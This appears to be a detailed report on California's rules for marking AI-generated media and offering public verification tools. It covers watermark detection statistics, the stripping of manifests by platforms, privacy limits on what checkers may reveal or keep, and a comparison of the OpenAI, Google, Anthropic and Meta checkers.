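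Someone checking a photograph can learn almost nothing from a missing manifest. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* observes that, to deter people from removing manifests, a checker would have to treat any file without one as suspect. That could work only if genuine photographs usually had manifests, and most still don't.

Several tests in 2025 and 2026 examined what happens to marked files when they are posted on social media. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora and confirmed that its manifest included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". They posted it on eight platforms, and all eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

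Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025 with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It repeated the test in March 2026, using tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest did best in the second test, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

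Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) describe the most recent test in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On 21 September 2026, they uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also uploaded the eight videos among them to YouTube.

| Test | Material | Labelled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 (33%) |
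| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 files on 5 platforms | From 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads to 4 platforms | 36 (61%) |

The totals are not strictly comparable, because the testers used different files and platforms. Missing marks explain few of the failures in September, since 18 of the 23 uploads that platforms did not label came from tools whose files carried machine-readable marks. YouTube labelled a Luma video that had only a visible watermark but missed an OpenAI video that had signed metadata.

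Labelling has probably improved, but a label displayed on a platform does not help a tool that checks the file. A platform can read a manifest, display a label and then discard the manifest, so anyone who saves the picture gets a file without the manifest. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks. Only TikTok consistently added a C2PA record of its own label. The surviving original marks were ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could read, presumably SynthID watermarks.

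For now, if a voter saves a picture from a social network and uploads it to a provider's tool, the tool will probably not find the manifest. This may change after 1 January 2027, when large platforms must start preserving such data where feasible.

Shared standards don't guarantee that every tool can read every file. IPTC reports that in March 2026 Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's. Instagram appeared to read IPTC's ordinary metadata but not C2PA, while LinkedIn appeared to read C2PA but not the IPTC metadata. A small developer that relies on another company's tool, as SB 1000 allows, should test its own files with that tool to make sure it can read them.

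### How a watermark detector decides

SynthID consists of two neural networks. The *encoder* adds a pattern to a finished picture by slightly changing its pixels. The *decoder* gives any picture a score, which is higher when the pattern is more likely to be present. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), who built the system at Google DeepMind, explain in *SynthID-Image* how developers train such a pair. The developers give the decoder marked and unmarked pictures, many of them cropped, compressed or otherwise altered. They then adjust both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, while limiting how much the encoder may change a picture.

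A stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see. A longer hidden message also takes up room that designers could have used to make a shorter one more durable.

As with a classifier, the developer sets a threshold for the score. The simplest version hides the same string of 32 bits (zeros and ones) in every picture. The decoder reads 32 bits from each upload and counts how many match the expected string. If each bit of an unmarked photograph has an even chance of matching, about 16 will match. Suppose the tool reports a watermark only when at least 28 match. Its false positive rate is then

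$$P(M \ge 28)=\frac{\binom{32}{28}+\binom{32}{29}+\binom{32}{30}+\binom{32}{31}+\binom{32}{32}}{2^{32}}=\frac{41{,}449}{4{,}294{,}967{,}296}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching bits. The result is about 1 in 100,000, so a tool that checked a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about ten.

A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more damaged copies. Suppose that after compression, the decoder has a 90% chance of reading each bit of a marked picture correctly, independently of the other bits.

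| Matches required, out of 32 | Unmarked photographs wrongly flagged | Damaged marked copies found |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | About 1 in 290 | 99.7% |
| 28 | About 1 in 100,000 | 79% |
| 32 | About 1 in 4.3 billion | 3% |

In practice the bits of an unmarked photograph don't behave quite like fair coin flips, so this formula can understate the errors. Gowal and colleagues prefer to measure the false positive rate directly. They run the decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and calculate, for each upload,

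$$p=\frac{1+k}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of unmarked pictures in the set and $k$ is how many of them score at least as high as the upload. With 9,999 pictures, of which nine score at least as high, $p$ is 10/10,000, or 0.001. A tool that reports a watermark only when $p$ is 0.001 or less will wrongly flag at most about one unmarked file in a thousand, as long as the files people upload resemble those in the set. To support a rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need at least 99,999 such pictures.

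The developer can run a second test against a set of marked pictures and have the tool return no verdict when the two tests don't give a clear result. The Act does not rule this out, since it only requires that a user can "assess" the file's origin.

The 32-bit example also assumes that the tool checks for one known string. If each picture carries its own identifier, the tool has to accept many strings, and each one gives an unmarked photograph another chance to match. With 1,000 valid strings, the false positive rate rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, and with billions of strings the test is useless. SynthID avoids this by using one score to detect whether there is a watermark and decoding the message separately.

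### How well watermarks survive editing

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs. They resized the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 kinds of change, first at random strengths and then at the harshest setting for each. They set the detection threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the harshest changes. They also tested several rivals. The Watermark Anything Model (WAM), an openly available system from Meta, came closest to SynthID-O overall.

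| Type of change | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest | WAM, random strength | WAM, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None except resizing | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |
| Spatial | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 81.29% | 84.00% |
| Several changes combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |
| All changes | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |

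Each percentage is the share of marked pictures that a detector found. The researchers published results for groups of edits, not for individual edits. Compression is presumably in the "quality" group and cropping in the "spatial" group.

A watermark that survives compression may still fail when someone crops or rotates the picture. StegaStamp, an older system, recognised every picture after quality changes but only about 25% after spatial changes of random strength. Adobe's TrustMark-Q recognised about 41%. StegaStamp also damaged the pictures most visibly, according to human raters. A provider that advertises a "robust" watermark should specify which edits it has tested.

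SynthID-O's results are impressive, but they come from its own developers. A false positive rate of 0.1% is also rather high for a busy public tool, which would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked files, a hundred times as many as in the 32-bit example. The paper doesn't report how many marked pictures SynthID-O would find at a stricter threshold.

The test photographs also leave out many kinds of images that people generate. Gowal and colleagues found logos, pixel art, sparse drawings and black-and-white pictures harder to watermark because they leave less room to hide a pattern. They note that a provider can choose not to watermark nearly uniform images. California's marking duty has no exception for plain pictures, so a provider that left them unmarked would have to rely on the duty's feasibility limit.

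Young and colleagues warn that a file can hold only so many watermarks before detection errors increase. The marking duty now covers altered content, so a picture edited with several companies' tools could collect several marks.

There is less evidence on video and sound, which the Act treats the same way as still images. Gowal and colleagues say that Google has watermarked video frames, and they expect their general lessons to apply to audio, but they give detection rates only for still images. They tested VideoSeal, a Meta system designed mainly for video, on photographs. The upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues offers a little evidence that SynthID survives video processing on social media, but at most five of their 17 files carried SynthID, and only two of those were videos. A provider can't infer from a 99.98% detection rate on photographs that its tool will recognise a compressed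 voice message.

High laboratory scores also don't ensure that a provider's public tool works. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports 243 tests from August 2026, in which only one dedicated detector recognised every image from its own company's generator. Missing marks could explain some failures, since even a good decoder can't find a pattern the generator never added. The Washington Post reported in 2025, for example, that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

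A provider also has to support old watermarks. It can improve its decoder at any time, but pictures made with an earlier encoder will keep circulating. Gowal and colleagues expect to have to detect several generations of SynthID at once, which takes more computing and complicates the decision rule.

### Using a watermark to recover a lost manifest

A watermark is too short to hold a whole manifest, but it can hold an identifier for looking one up. When the generator makes the bridge picture, it signs a manifest, attaches it to the file and saves a copy in a database under a unique identifier. It then embeds the identifier in the pixels as a watermark. If a social network later strips the manifest, the company's tool can read the identifier and retrieve the saved copy.

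The 2024 law allowed a latent disclosure to link to a permanent web page instead of containing every detail. A watermark could supply the unique identifier that the law required, and the tool could combine it with a fixed web address to find the page. A court would have to accept that this identifier counts as a link, even though only the company's tool can turn it into an address. That seems a fair reading, because the user reaches the same information.

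The saved manifest can also contain more than the Act requires. Young and colleagues recommend that checking sites show which parts of a picture someone edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. A provider that did so would restore the detail about AI-made parts that the Legislature dropped in August 2024.

Reading an identifier is harder than detecting a watermark, because a single wrong bit can lead to the wrong record or to none. Across all the image changes at random strength, SynthID-O's decoder read 99.59% of its 136 bits correctly. If errors hit each bit independently, it would read the whole message correctly in only about 57% of pictures. The real share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly damaged pictures. After the harshest combinations of changes, the decoder read 89% of the bits correctly, so a message without error correction would almost never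 be read without errors.

Providers can protect the identifier with redundancy. Thirty-four bits are enough to number 17 billion pictures, more than the ten billion images and video frames that Google had marked by October 2025. A 136-bit message could hold four copies of each of those bits, so a tool could usually correct an occasional error by taking the most common value. More sophisticated codes correct errors more reliably. WAM's message has only 32 bits, enough to number about 4.3 billion pictures if the provider uses none of them for redundancy.

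The database also has to last. If the company closes, deletes its records or moves its website, the decoder may read the identifier correctly but find no matching record. Whether a disclosure is "permanent", the word the Act uses, therefore depends more on how the company maintains its website than on the watermark. Young and colleagues say the industry still needs to work out how to run these databases, including whether several companies should share one.

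### How Microsoft ranks the combinations

The Microsoft researchers worked through 60 possible outcomes for a file from a system that uses signed manifests, watermarks and perceptual hashes. They assumed the company generates and signs files on secure servers and links each watermark and hash to a saved manifest. They rated how confidently a tool could tell the user where the file came from.

| What the tool finds | Confidence | Outcomes |
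|---|---|---|
| Attached manifest is valid and its content hash matches the file | High | 16 |
| Watermark leads to a saved manifest whose content hash matches the file | High | 4 |
| Watermark leads to a saved manifest, but the content hash does not match | Low | 10 |
| Perceptual hash matches, but the watermark is missing, unreadable or leads to no manifest | Lowest | 18 |
| No perceptual hash match, and no watermark that leads to a manifest | None | 12 |

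These counts are not probabilities. Most files that people check today would fall in the last row, because they never had a manifest.

High confidence requires the content hash to match the file exactly. A watermark can therefore restore high confidence when a website has removed the manifest but left the picture untouched. If the website has also compressed the picture, as most do, the tool may recover the right manifest but can't prove that the picture is the one the company signed. The hash would fail to match whether somebody had compressed the bridge picture or painted a second car into the river.

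Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that tools showing other results clearly mark them as less certain. This would protect users from trusting a doubtful match, but it suits California's duty poorly because Microsoft's rating reflects whether a file is an exact copy of what the company signed, while the Act concerns whether the company's system created or altered it. If a compressed copy of the bridge picture still has a clear watermark, the watermark is good evidence of its origin even though the content hash no longer matches.

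A tool that hid this result might fail to let the driver "assess" the picture's origin. It would be better for the tool to report that it found the company's watermark and that the picture has changed since the company signed it. A perceptual hash match alone is different, because the original photograph may also match the hash of an edited version, so the Microsoft researchers' caution seems right in that case.

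### Can a mark be "extraordinarily difficult to remove"?

According to a California Assembly bill analysis, the 2024 law required a latent disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues list this requirement among legal requirements that are not technically feasible. Researchers have shown that embedded marks can be deliberately removed and forged. The Microsoft team expects that skilled attackers could defeat even the best invisible watermarks, and that state-backed attackers could undermine all three methods together.

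This objection rules out "permanent" but is weaker against the rest of the phrase, because removing a disclosure can be extraordinarily difficult without being impossible, and the Act requires only what is feasible. Whether a disclosure meets that standard depends largely on whose difficulty counts. Someone with a phone and the usual editing apps would struggle to remove SynthID, if the published figures hold up, but a specialist would find it much easier. That difference can disappear quickly, because a specialist can build a website that removes the disclosure for everyone. Services that removed Sora's visible logo appeared online within weeks of the app's release.

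Signed metadata alone falls short of the standard because a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A provider of images would find it hard to argue that nothing better was feasible, since several watermarking systems are free to download. The argument would be stronger for unusual formats or black-and-white images, for which Young and colleagues say robust watermarks don't yet exist.

Metadata resists tampering much better than watermarks do. Changing the date in a signed manifest breaks the signature, which the tool can detect. A watermark usually has no such signature, so a tool that finds a watermark can't confirm that the provider's system put it there. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark only if the picture also resembles an entry in the provider's archive. This would catch some forgeries, but only while the provider kept the archive.

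A provider comes closest to the standard by using a manifest to protect the details and a watermark to survive ordinary copying. The Act requires the provider to make its mark hard to remove and to give the public a tool that detects it. These duties conflict because public access can help an attacker learn how the mark works. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public.

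The two people with the tattoo app could use an open system such as WAM, but Gowal and colleagues warn that marks are particularly easy to defeat when the software is public. SynthID-O is available only through partnerships. The Act doesn't settle whether "technically feasible" means feasible for the best-equipped company or for the provider in question. If the standard is the best-equipped company, the pair might have to license a watermark from a much larger company.

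The standard is even harder to meet for a developer whose model people run on their own computers, because users can often remove the marking step. The feasibility limit probably excuses the developer for pictures made without that step, but a tool that reads marks will never detect them.

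## What may the tool reveal or keep about people, and whom may it turn away?

A file's metadata can hold more than the name of an AI system. According to a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature, it can contain personal information about whoever made or edited the file, and a photograph's metadata may include the exact place where someone took it. When people upload a file to a checking tool, the company receives the file and the internet address of their phone or computer. The Act protects both the people who make files and the people who check them, and SB 1000 rewrote the rules for each group.

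### The person who made the file

The 2024 ban on showing personal provenance data, such as a maker's name, protected people with good reason to stay anonymous, like someone who used an image generator to mock a powerful official. But it also required the tool to hide the names of artists who wanted credit.

AB 853 relaxed the ban before it took effect by excluding "information contained within a digital signature" from personal provenance data. If the exclusion covered only the signer's identity, it did little for an artist using an image generator, because the company usually signs the manifest. The ban hardly applied to signed files if the exclusion covered everything the signature protects. The narrower reading seems better, because the Act defined a digital signature as a method of identifying whoever vouches for "the signed section", which suggests that the signature is separate from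 the section.

SB 1000 deleted both the term "personal provenance data" and the exception for signatures. The tool now must not output any personal information it detects in the content, unless the user whom the information concerns has expressly consented to including it. According to the final text on CalMatters, the company must first give that user a notice that does two things:

1. It identifies the personal information that the tool may output.
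2. It warns that once the user exports the file, the information becomes part of its "permanent digital footprint", and nobody can retract it from copies already in circulation.

The Senate's privacy committee explained that some users may want attribution. Suppose an illustrator makes a concert poster with an image generator. The company shows the notice, and the illustrator chooses to include a name and website but not an email address. When a fan checks the poster, the Act permits the company's tool to show the name and website but doesn't require it to. The consent must cover information "specified by the user", so a button that added every detail in the illustrator's account would probably not be enough.

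The illustrator may later regret the choice, perhaps because of a stalker. The company could stop its own tool from showing the name, though the Act does not expressly require it to do so on request. Anyone with other software could still read the name in existing copies.

The consent rule works less well for a photographer. Suppose a news photographer sets a camera to write their name into every picture, and an editor uploads one to an AI company's tool to see whether AI altered it. The tool finds the name, but the photographer never saw the required notice, because the Act does not require camera makers to give one. Unless the name falls outside the definition of personal information, the tool must hide the credit the photographer wanted people to see.

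A similar problem arises when one AI company gets consent and another company's tool reads the file. The second company can't know about the consent unless the file records it, and the Act doesn't require that. A cautious company would therefore show names only from files that its own system marked.

### What counts as personal information

The Act takes its definition of personal information from California's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *SB-1223 Consumer privacy* (2024) sets out that definition in full. It covers information that someone could reasonably link, directly or indirectly, with a particular "consumer or household". Examples include names, email addresses, locations, and audio and visual information. The definition also includes personal information in metadata and in image, audio and video files. A recognisable face or voice can therefore count, even if the file doesn't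 name the person.

Young and colleagues recommend that tools show a thumbnail of the original. But if someone used AI to remove a child from a family photograph before posting it, a thumbnail stored in the manifest could show the child's face to strangers. A company that displays such thumbnails would need consent or another legal reason to show the face.

The unique identifier in each mark could also be personal information if the company's records connect it to an account, because someone with access to those records could link it to the user. In that case, the tool should leave the identifier out of its results. The voter would lose little, since they could learn nothing useful about the burning drop box from a string of letters and numbers. If nobody could reasonably make that link, the identifier may instead count as system provenance data, which the tool must show.

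Read literally, the ban on showing personal information protects only a "consumer", defined as a California resident, so it doesn't cover an illustrator in Nevada. But a tool usually can't determine where a file's maker lives, so the safest course is to treat everyone as a Californian.

The Civil Code also excludes publicly available information, including anything a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made available to the general public. The news photographer's name might qualify if a newspaper had printed it beside the picture. But if an automated tool finds only a name in a file, the business running the tool has little basis for that belief.

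Another exclusion covers truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. Someone who fakes a picture of a burning ballot drop box and leaves their name in the file might lose protection under it. Few companies would want their software to decide automatically whether the exclusion applies, particularly since someone could have put an innocent person's name in the metadata.

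Privacy advocates consider the exclusion for public information too wide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2026), an analysis of the bill SB 435, quotes Oakland Privacy's argument that people often can't work out how to restrict who sees their information online. In its June 2026 form, the bill would have required that the person or widely distributed media had actually made the information public, rather than letting a company rely on a reasonable belief that they had.

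### The person who checks a file

SB 1000 replaced several specific rules about the tool's users and their uploads with a general limit.

| Subject | 2024 law | SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting or keeping users' personal information | Banned, except contact details from people who gave feedback and agreed to be contacted | Only if "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act, or to contact people who agree to it |
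| Using, selling or sharing it | Contact details only for evaluating and improving the tool | Same "strictly necessary" limit, with use also allowed for agreed contact |
| Keeping uploaded files | No longer than necessary to comply with the tool section | No separate limit |
| Personal information in uploaded files | No keeping of personal provenance data | Same "strictly necessary" limit as for users' information |
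| Demanding personal information in return for access | No separate rule | Only if strictly necessary to comply with the Act |

SB 1000 broadened the restrictions on using, selling and sharing personal information, but loosened the rule on collecting users' information. Morrison Foerster told clients that the bill broadened the restrictions on handling personal information, which is therefore only partly right. The old ban on collection was almost impossible to obey literally, because a website has to receive a visitor's internet protocol (IP) address to reply. CalPrivacy's *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, confirms that IP addresses count as personal information.

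A company can now receive a user's IP address because an online tool can't run without it. But the company can't use the address for advertising, or sell a list of the journalists who checked a picture of a particular politician.

### What happens to uploaded files

The Legislature dropped the separate limit on keeping uploaded files, so a file's protection depends on what it contains. Suppose a grandfather in Fresno receives a voice message that seems to be his granddaughter asking for bail money, and he uploads it to a tool. Even if AI cloned her voice, people could reasonably link the recording to her. If she lives in California and the recording isn't public, the tool's provider can't keep it longer than strictly necessary to comply with the Act.

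The Civil Code definition restores much of the old protection for private files that show or record people. It does not protect a picture without people, such as one of a burning drop box, or a furniture maker's unreleased design. A photograph that has circulated widely may also lose protection, even if it shows faces, because the company can argue that it is publicly available. The Act would no longer stop the company from keeping files that lack protection indefinitely or training an AI model on them, though copyright or the company's own privacy promises might.

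The 2024 wording was simpler for the public because it covered every upload, with or without personal information. Losing that coverage hurts anyone who checks confidential work.

### Can a provider improve the tool without this data?

TechNet wanted providers to have more freedom to use data from the tool. It told the Assembly committee that the June draft restricted "limited operational data needed to maintain and improve disclosure tools" and relied too heavily on users' feedback. The Legislature left the restriction on data unchanged in the final version.

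The objection has some merit. A voter who receives a wrong result usually doesn't know it is wrong, so they won't report it. The people most likely to complain are those who know where a file came from, such as a photographer whose real picture the tool attributed to AI. Feedback may therefore reveal some false positives but miss many marks the tool failed to find.

Providers can still learn a good deal without personal information. The Civil Code's definition of personal information excludes aggregate and properly deidentified information, so a company can count how often the tool fails to read a certain file type. It can also make its own test pictures, then crop and compress them. But it loses a ready supply of real, damaged files showing identifiable people, which may contain problems its engineers didn't think to test.

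The duty to collect users' feedback makes it less clear whether the provider may keep the picture. If the photographer reports an error, the provider can argue that it needs the picture to investigate. This seems reasonable, but a prosecutor could answer that the Act doesn't require the provider to try to improve the tool, so keeping the picture isn't *strictly* necessary.

A photographer's permission might not be enough for a company to use a submitted photograph for testing. SB 1000 lets a company use personal information to contact someone who agrees to be contacted, but it has no similar exception for people who want to donate files for testing. Adding one would have answered much of TechNet's objection and left the choice with users, though it would still be unclear who must agree when a photograph shows several people.

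### When a provider can limit access

If people can submit unlimited altered copies of a file to a public checker, its answers help them learn how to remove or forge the mark it detects. Detailed answers, such as a numerical score, generally help more than a plain result.

The 2024 law let a provider limit access to its tool only for "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of its AI system. Removing a watermark from a picture does not necessarily harm the system that made the picture, so a provider that wanted to limit access to prevent such removal would have had to argue that its watermarks were part of the system's integrity.

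SB 1000 still lets a provider limit access to its tool because of demonstrable risks to its system, and it adds a second ground, "to prevent misuse of the tool for malicious purposes". Senator Becker had acknowledged that some marking methods could not yet withstand "adversarial exploitation". The word "demonstrable" applies only to risks to the system, so a provider can probably act against misuse of the tool before anyone has attempted it. The limits must still be reasonable, and the tool must remain publicly accessible. A provider could block someone who is attacking its tool, but admitting only approved researchers would shut out the voters and newsrooms the Act is meant to help.

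### Rate limits, logins and fees

A *rate limit*, which caps how many files someone can check in a given period, is the easiest restriction to justify. A cap of 50 files a day would hardly affect a voter but would slow an automated attack. It might be too low for a newsroom, so a reasonable provider would let users request a higher limit.

Even a rate limit usually requires some personal information, because the provider needs to recognise repeated requests from the same IP address. The provider can make a good case that it needs this information to comply with the Act, though a strict reader could object that the Act permits access limits without requiring them. The Act also requires marks to be extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible, and unlimited checks would make them easier to remove. This justifies a short-lived count of requests better than a permanent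 history of everything each visitor has checked.

Logins are harder to justify because account names and email addresses are personal information. The 2024 law therefore left almost no room for logins. The early drafts of SB 1000 would have let providers collect what was "reasonably necessary for user authentication" (checking who a user is). On 9 June the Legislature replaced that phrase with the "strictly necessary" limit.

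The Legislature removed the words that expressly permitted authentication, and a rate limit will often be enough to protect an ordinary web page, so requiring a login there is risky, even if accounts are free and open to everyone. A provider could argue that the new wording still allows a login when nothing else would protect the tool. A login requirement is easier to defend for an API, where a separate key for each caller lets the provider cut off one attacker without affecting everyone else. The provider doesn't need the caller's real name to issue a key.

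The rule on access covers the generative AI system as well as the tool. Read literally, it would bar a company from requiring an email address or a payment card from people who want to generate pictures, since the company needs neither to comply with the Act. The March draft tied this rule to the information needed to show personal details with consent, which suggests that the Legislature may have meant only to stop companies from making users put their names in files. The final wording is much wider, and a court would have to read it narrowly to avoid disrupting ordinary paid services.

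The Act requires providers to offer a tool "at no cost to the user" that meets all the criteria, including that people can use it without visiting the provider's website. A provider that offers a free web page but charges for every API call would therefore probably have broken the 2024 law. Under SB 1000, it could perhaps comply by also offering a free browser extension, if a court accepts that an API is only one example of the required technology.

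A free monthly allowance with fees for heavier use is easier to defend, because the Act allows reasonable limits. But a limit must serve security or prevent malicious misuse, and a provider that lifts the limit for anyone who pays would struggle to explain how it stops attackers who can pay.

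## Which tools have providers released, and do they meet the duty?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have each opened a public checker for content from their own systems. Each checker appears to fall short of SB 1000 in at least one respect, but no court or regulator has ruled on any of them, and a company may offer features that it hasn't documented.

### OpenAI's page does not accept video

OpenAI launched its verification page on 19 May 2026 for images only. It added audio and an API on 31 July, two days before California's duty began, and by late November the page also accepted PDFs. A visitor uploads one file and learns whether the tool found C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or no supported signal. OpenAI doesn't mention a way to submit a URL.

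The API gives more detail. In an example from OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, the result includes the issuer of the metadata (OpenAI), the model that made the image and the time of creation. If another company signed the metadata, the API returns "not detected" but can still name that company. This may only partly meet the Act's requirement that a tool output any system provenance data it detects. For example, a newsroom that submitted a photograph from a camera with Content Credentials could learn who signed the record, but the guide doesn't say that the API would return the type of camera.

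OpenAI's API checks are free, but developers need a key, and OpenAI sets strict rate limits to prevent misuse. Files can be up to 50 MiB and audio up to 60 seconds long, so a newsroom would have to split a longer recording. Newsrooms and fact-checkers can apply for higher limits, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval. SB 1000 probably allows these restrictions, since it permits reasonable limits to prevent malicious use.

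OpenAI's terms on keeping files are less clear. It promises not to train models on the files people check, and not to store them unless the law requires it. But its developer guide excludes API checks from Zero Data Retention, an option that limits what OpenAI keeps from customers' requests. Perhaps OpenAI deletes the file but keeps a record of the request so it can catch abuse. SB 1000 would allow that if the record held no more personal information than strictly necessary.

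The clearest gap is OpenAI's lack of a tool for checking video. On its help page, OpenAI gives the reason as "Sora is discontinued", and it did end its video generator in April. But the same page lists sora-2, a video model, among the API models that OpenAI plans to retire soon and whose output its provenance signals don't cover. This implies developers could still make videos with sora-2 in late November. If so, almost two months after SB 1000 took effect, OpenAI had a public system producing unmarked videos and no tool for checking them. The Act has no grace period for models that a company is about to retire.

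The same list includes two older image models, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, so the page may also fail to detect new pictures that developers make with them. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that marking those pictures is technically infeasible, since it already marks pictures from its newer models.

OpenAI has a better argument about videos that people made with Sora before April. The Act defines a covered provider as someone who produces a system that "is" publicly accessible, so a system that closed before the duty began may fall outside it. The public still loses a way to check old Sora videos, which keep circulating, and some of them left Sora with signed metadata that a checker could read. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that journalists have tried checking screenshots from videos instead. This can work only if the video carried a watermark that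 survives in a single frame.

### Google's detector requires an account

Google first gave its SynthID Detector to selected testers in May 2025. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google opened the detector to everyone on 7 October 2026. The detector accepts images, video and audio, the three kinds of content the Act covers.

Google's *SynthID Detector* announcement says the tool highlights the parts of a file most likely to carry the watermark. This resembles the detail about AI-made parts that California's Legislature dropped in August 2024, but if a system watermarks an entire edited photograph, the highlighting won't show which part the system changed.

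Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. When Simons asked Google whether people could check files without logging in, a representative repeated that they needed one of those three accounts. This requirement appears to conflict with SB 1000's limit on demanding personal information. Google could argue that its detector needs more protection than most because it reads several companies' watermarks, which would make it especially useful to an attacker. But Google would have to explain why a rate limit was not enough.

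Google has other checkers that might meet the duty. It added SynthID checks for images to its Gemini app in November 2025, as *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains. By May 2026, according to Indicator, people could also check images, video and audio through Google's Lens, AI Mode, Circle to Search and Gemini in Chrome. They upload a file and ask, for example, whether AI created it. If any of these works without an account, Google could name it as the tool the law requires.

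Software access is a separate problem. Simons doesn't mention an API for the SynthID Detector. Google launched an AI Content Detection API for businesses in May 2026, but InfoQ (2026) reports that it accepts only images. This API works differently from the SynthID Detector, using machine learning to look for traces of AI in the pixels, and it covers other companies' popular models as well as Google's. Google says it doesn't keep the images.

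SB 1000 requires "a disclosure verification tool" that "meets all of the following criteria", which most naturally means a single tool that does everything. Google could argue that its portal, search features and API together make up one tool, but a newsroom that wanted to check a thousand videos automatically would apparently have no way to do it with them.

### Anthropic's checker reads only metadata

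Anthropic's Claude can produce files such as charts. The company's page *Check if files were made with Claude*, online by September 2026, lets people check image, video and audio files of up to 100 megabytes for C2PA metadata that points to Claude.

Anthropic's tool checks the file in the user's browser, so the file never leaves their device. This protects privacy better than the other three tools do. A furniture maker could check an unreleased design without giving Anthropic a copy.

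Anthropic's tool can't recognise a screenshot of a chart made by Claude, because Anthropic watermarks Claude's text but marks its files only with metadata, which a screenshot doesn't copy. Using metadata alone probably also fails to meet the Act's requirements for common image formats.

The metadata may also contain too little information to meet SB 1000, which requires a mark to convey whether the system created or altered the content. It records that Claude "made or processed" the file, and Anthropic says the metadata can't show whether Claude helped create the content. If one person asks Claude to draw a chart of house prices and another asks it to add a title to an existing chart, both files might carry the same statement.

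Anthropic doesn't mention a URL option or an API for checking files. It points out that any software that reads C2PA metadata can read Claude's, so a newsroom could check files without visiting Anthropic's website. That is useful, but the Act requires technology that lets a user "invoke the tool", meaning the provider's own tool or a third-party tool that the provider directs people to. Anthropic could probably meet this requirement fairly easily by publishing its checker as a program that others can run.

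### Meta's checker and the cropping test

Meta previewed its checker in July 2026, together with an image generator called Muse Image. EBU Spotlight reports that people can upload an image, video or audio file, or paste a public URL. The tool checks for Content Seal, a watermark Meta developed in-house.

Reuters tested the checker that month with 40 Muse Image pictures. According to OODA Loop's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, the checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta had promised that the checker could identify the model's pictures even after editing, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes*. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

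Siwei Lyu, who had not evaluated Meta's tool, told Reuters that cropping, resizing or heavy compression can weaken any watermark, depending on its design. His comments appear in University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026). Google DeepMind's comparison of SynthID with its rivals showed that a watermark's design is important.

The Reuters test was small and covered only one kind of edit, but it was realistic because people often crop pictures before sharing them. SB 1000's exclusion for cropping doesn't cover Meta here, since its system generated these pictures from scratch. However, a prosecutor would have no minimum detection rate to cite, and would have to argue that a tool that misses half the cropped copies doesn't let people "assess" where they came from.

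There has been little testing apart from Indicator's in August. EBU Spotlight found that Google's checker failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also reports that the Google, OpenAI and Meta checkers are all weak at checking heavily altered files. The tests in these reports focus on AI images that the tools miss, so they give little idea of how often the tools wrongly flag genuine photographs.

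### How the four tools compare

| Point | OpenAI | Google's SynthID Detector | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 19 May 2026 | 7 October 2026 | By September 2026 | July 2026, as a preview |
| Accepts | Images, audio, PDFs | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio |
| Looks for | C2PA metadata, SynthID | SynthID | C2PA metadata | Content Seal |
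| Meaning of a positive result | An OpenAI tool likely processed the file | The file carries a SynthID watermark | Claude was involved in producing the file | Meta's AI made the content |
| Upload or URL | Upload | Upload | File opened in the browser | Either |
| Works without visiting the website | Yes, through an API | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Login | API key; none mentioned for the page | Google, Apple or OpenAI account | None mentioned | Unclear |
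| Keeps files | No, unless the law requires it | Unclear | No, files stay on the device | Unclear |
| Clearest apparent gap | No video | Compulsory login | Misses files without metadata | Misses many cropped images |

None of the four companies appears to charge for checks on its web page.

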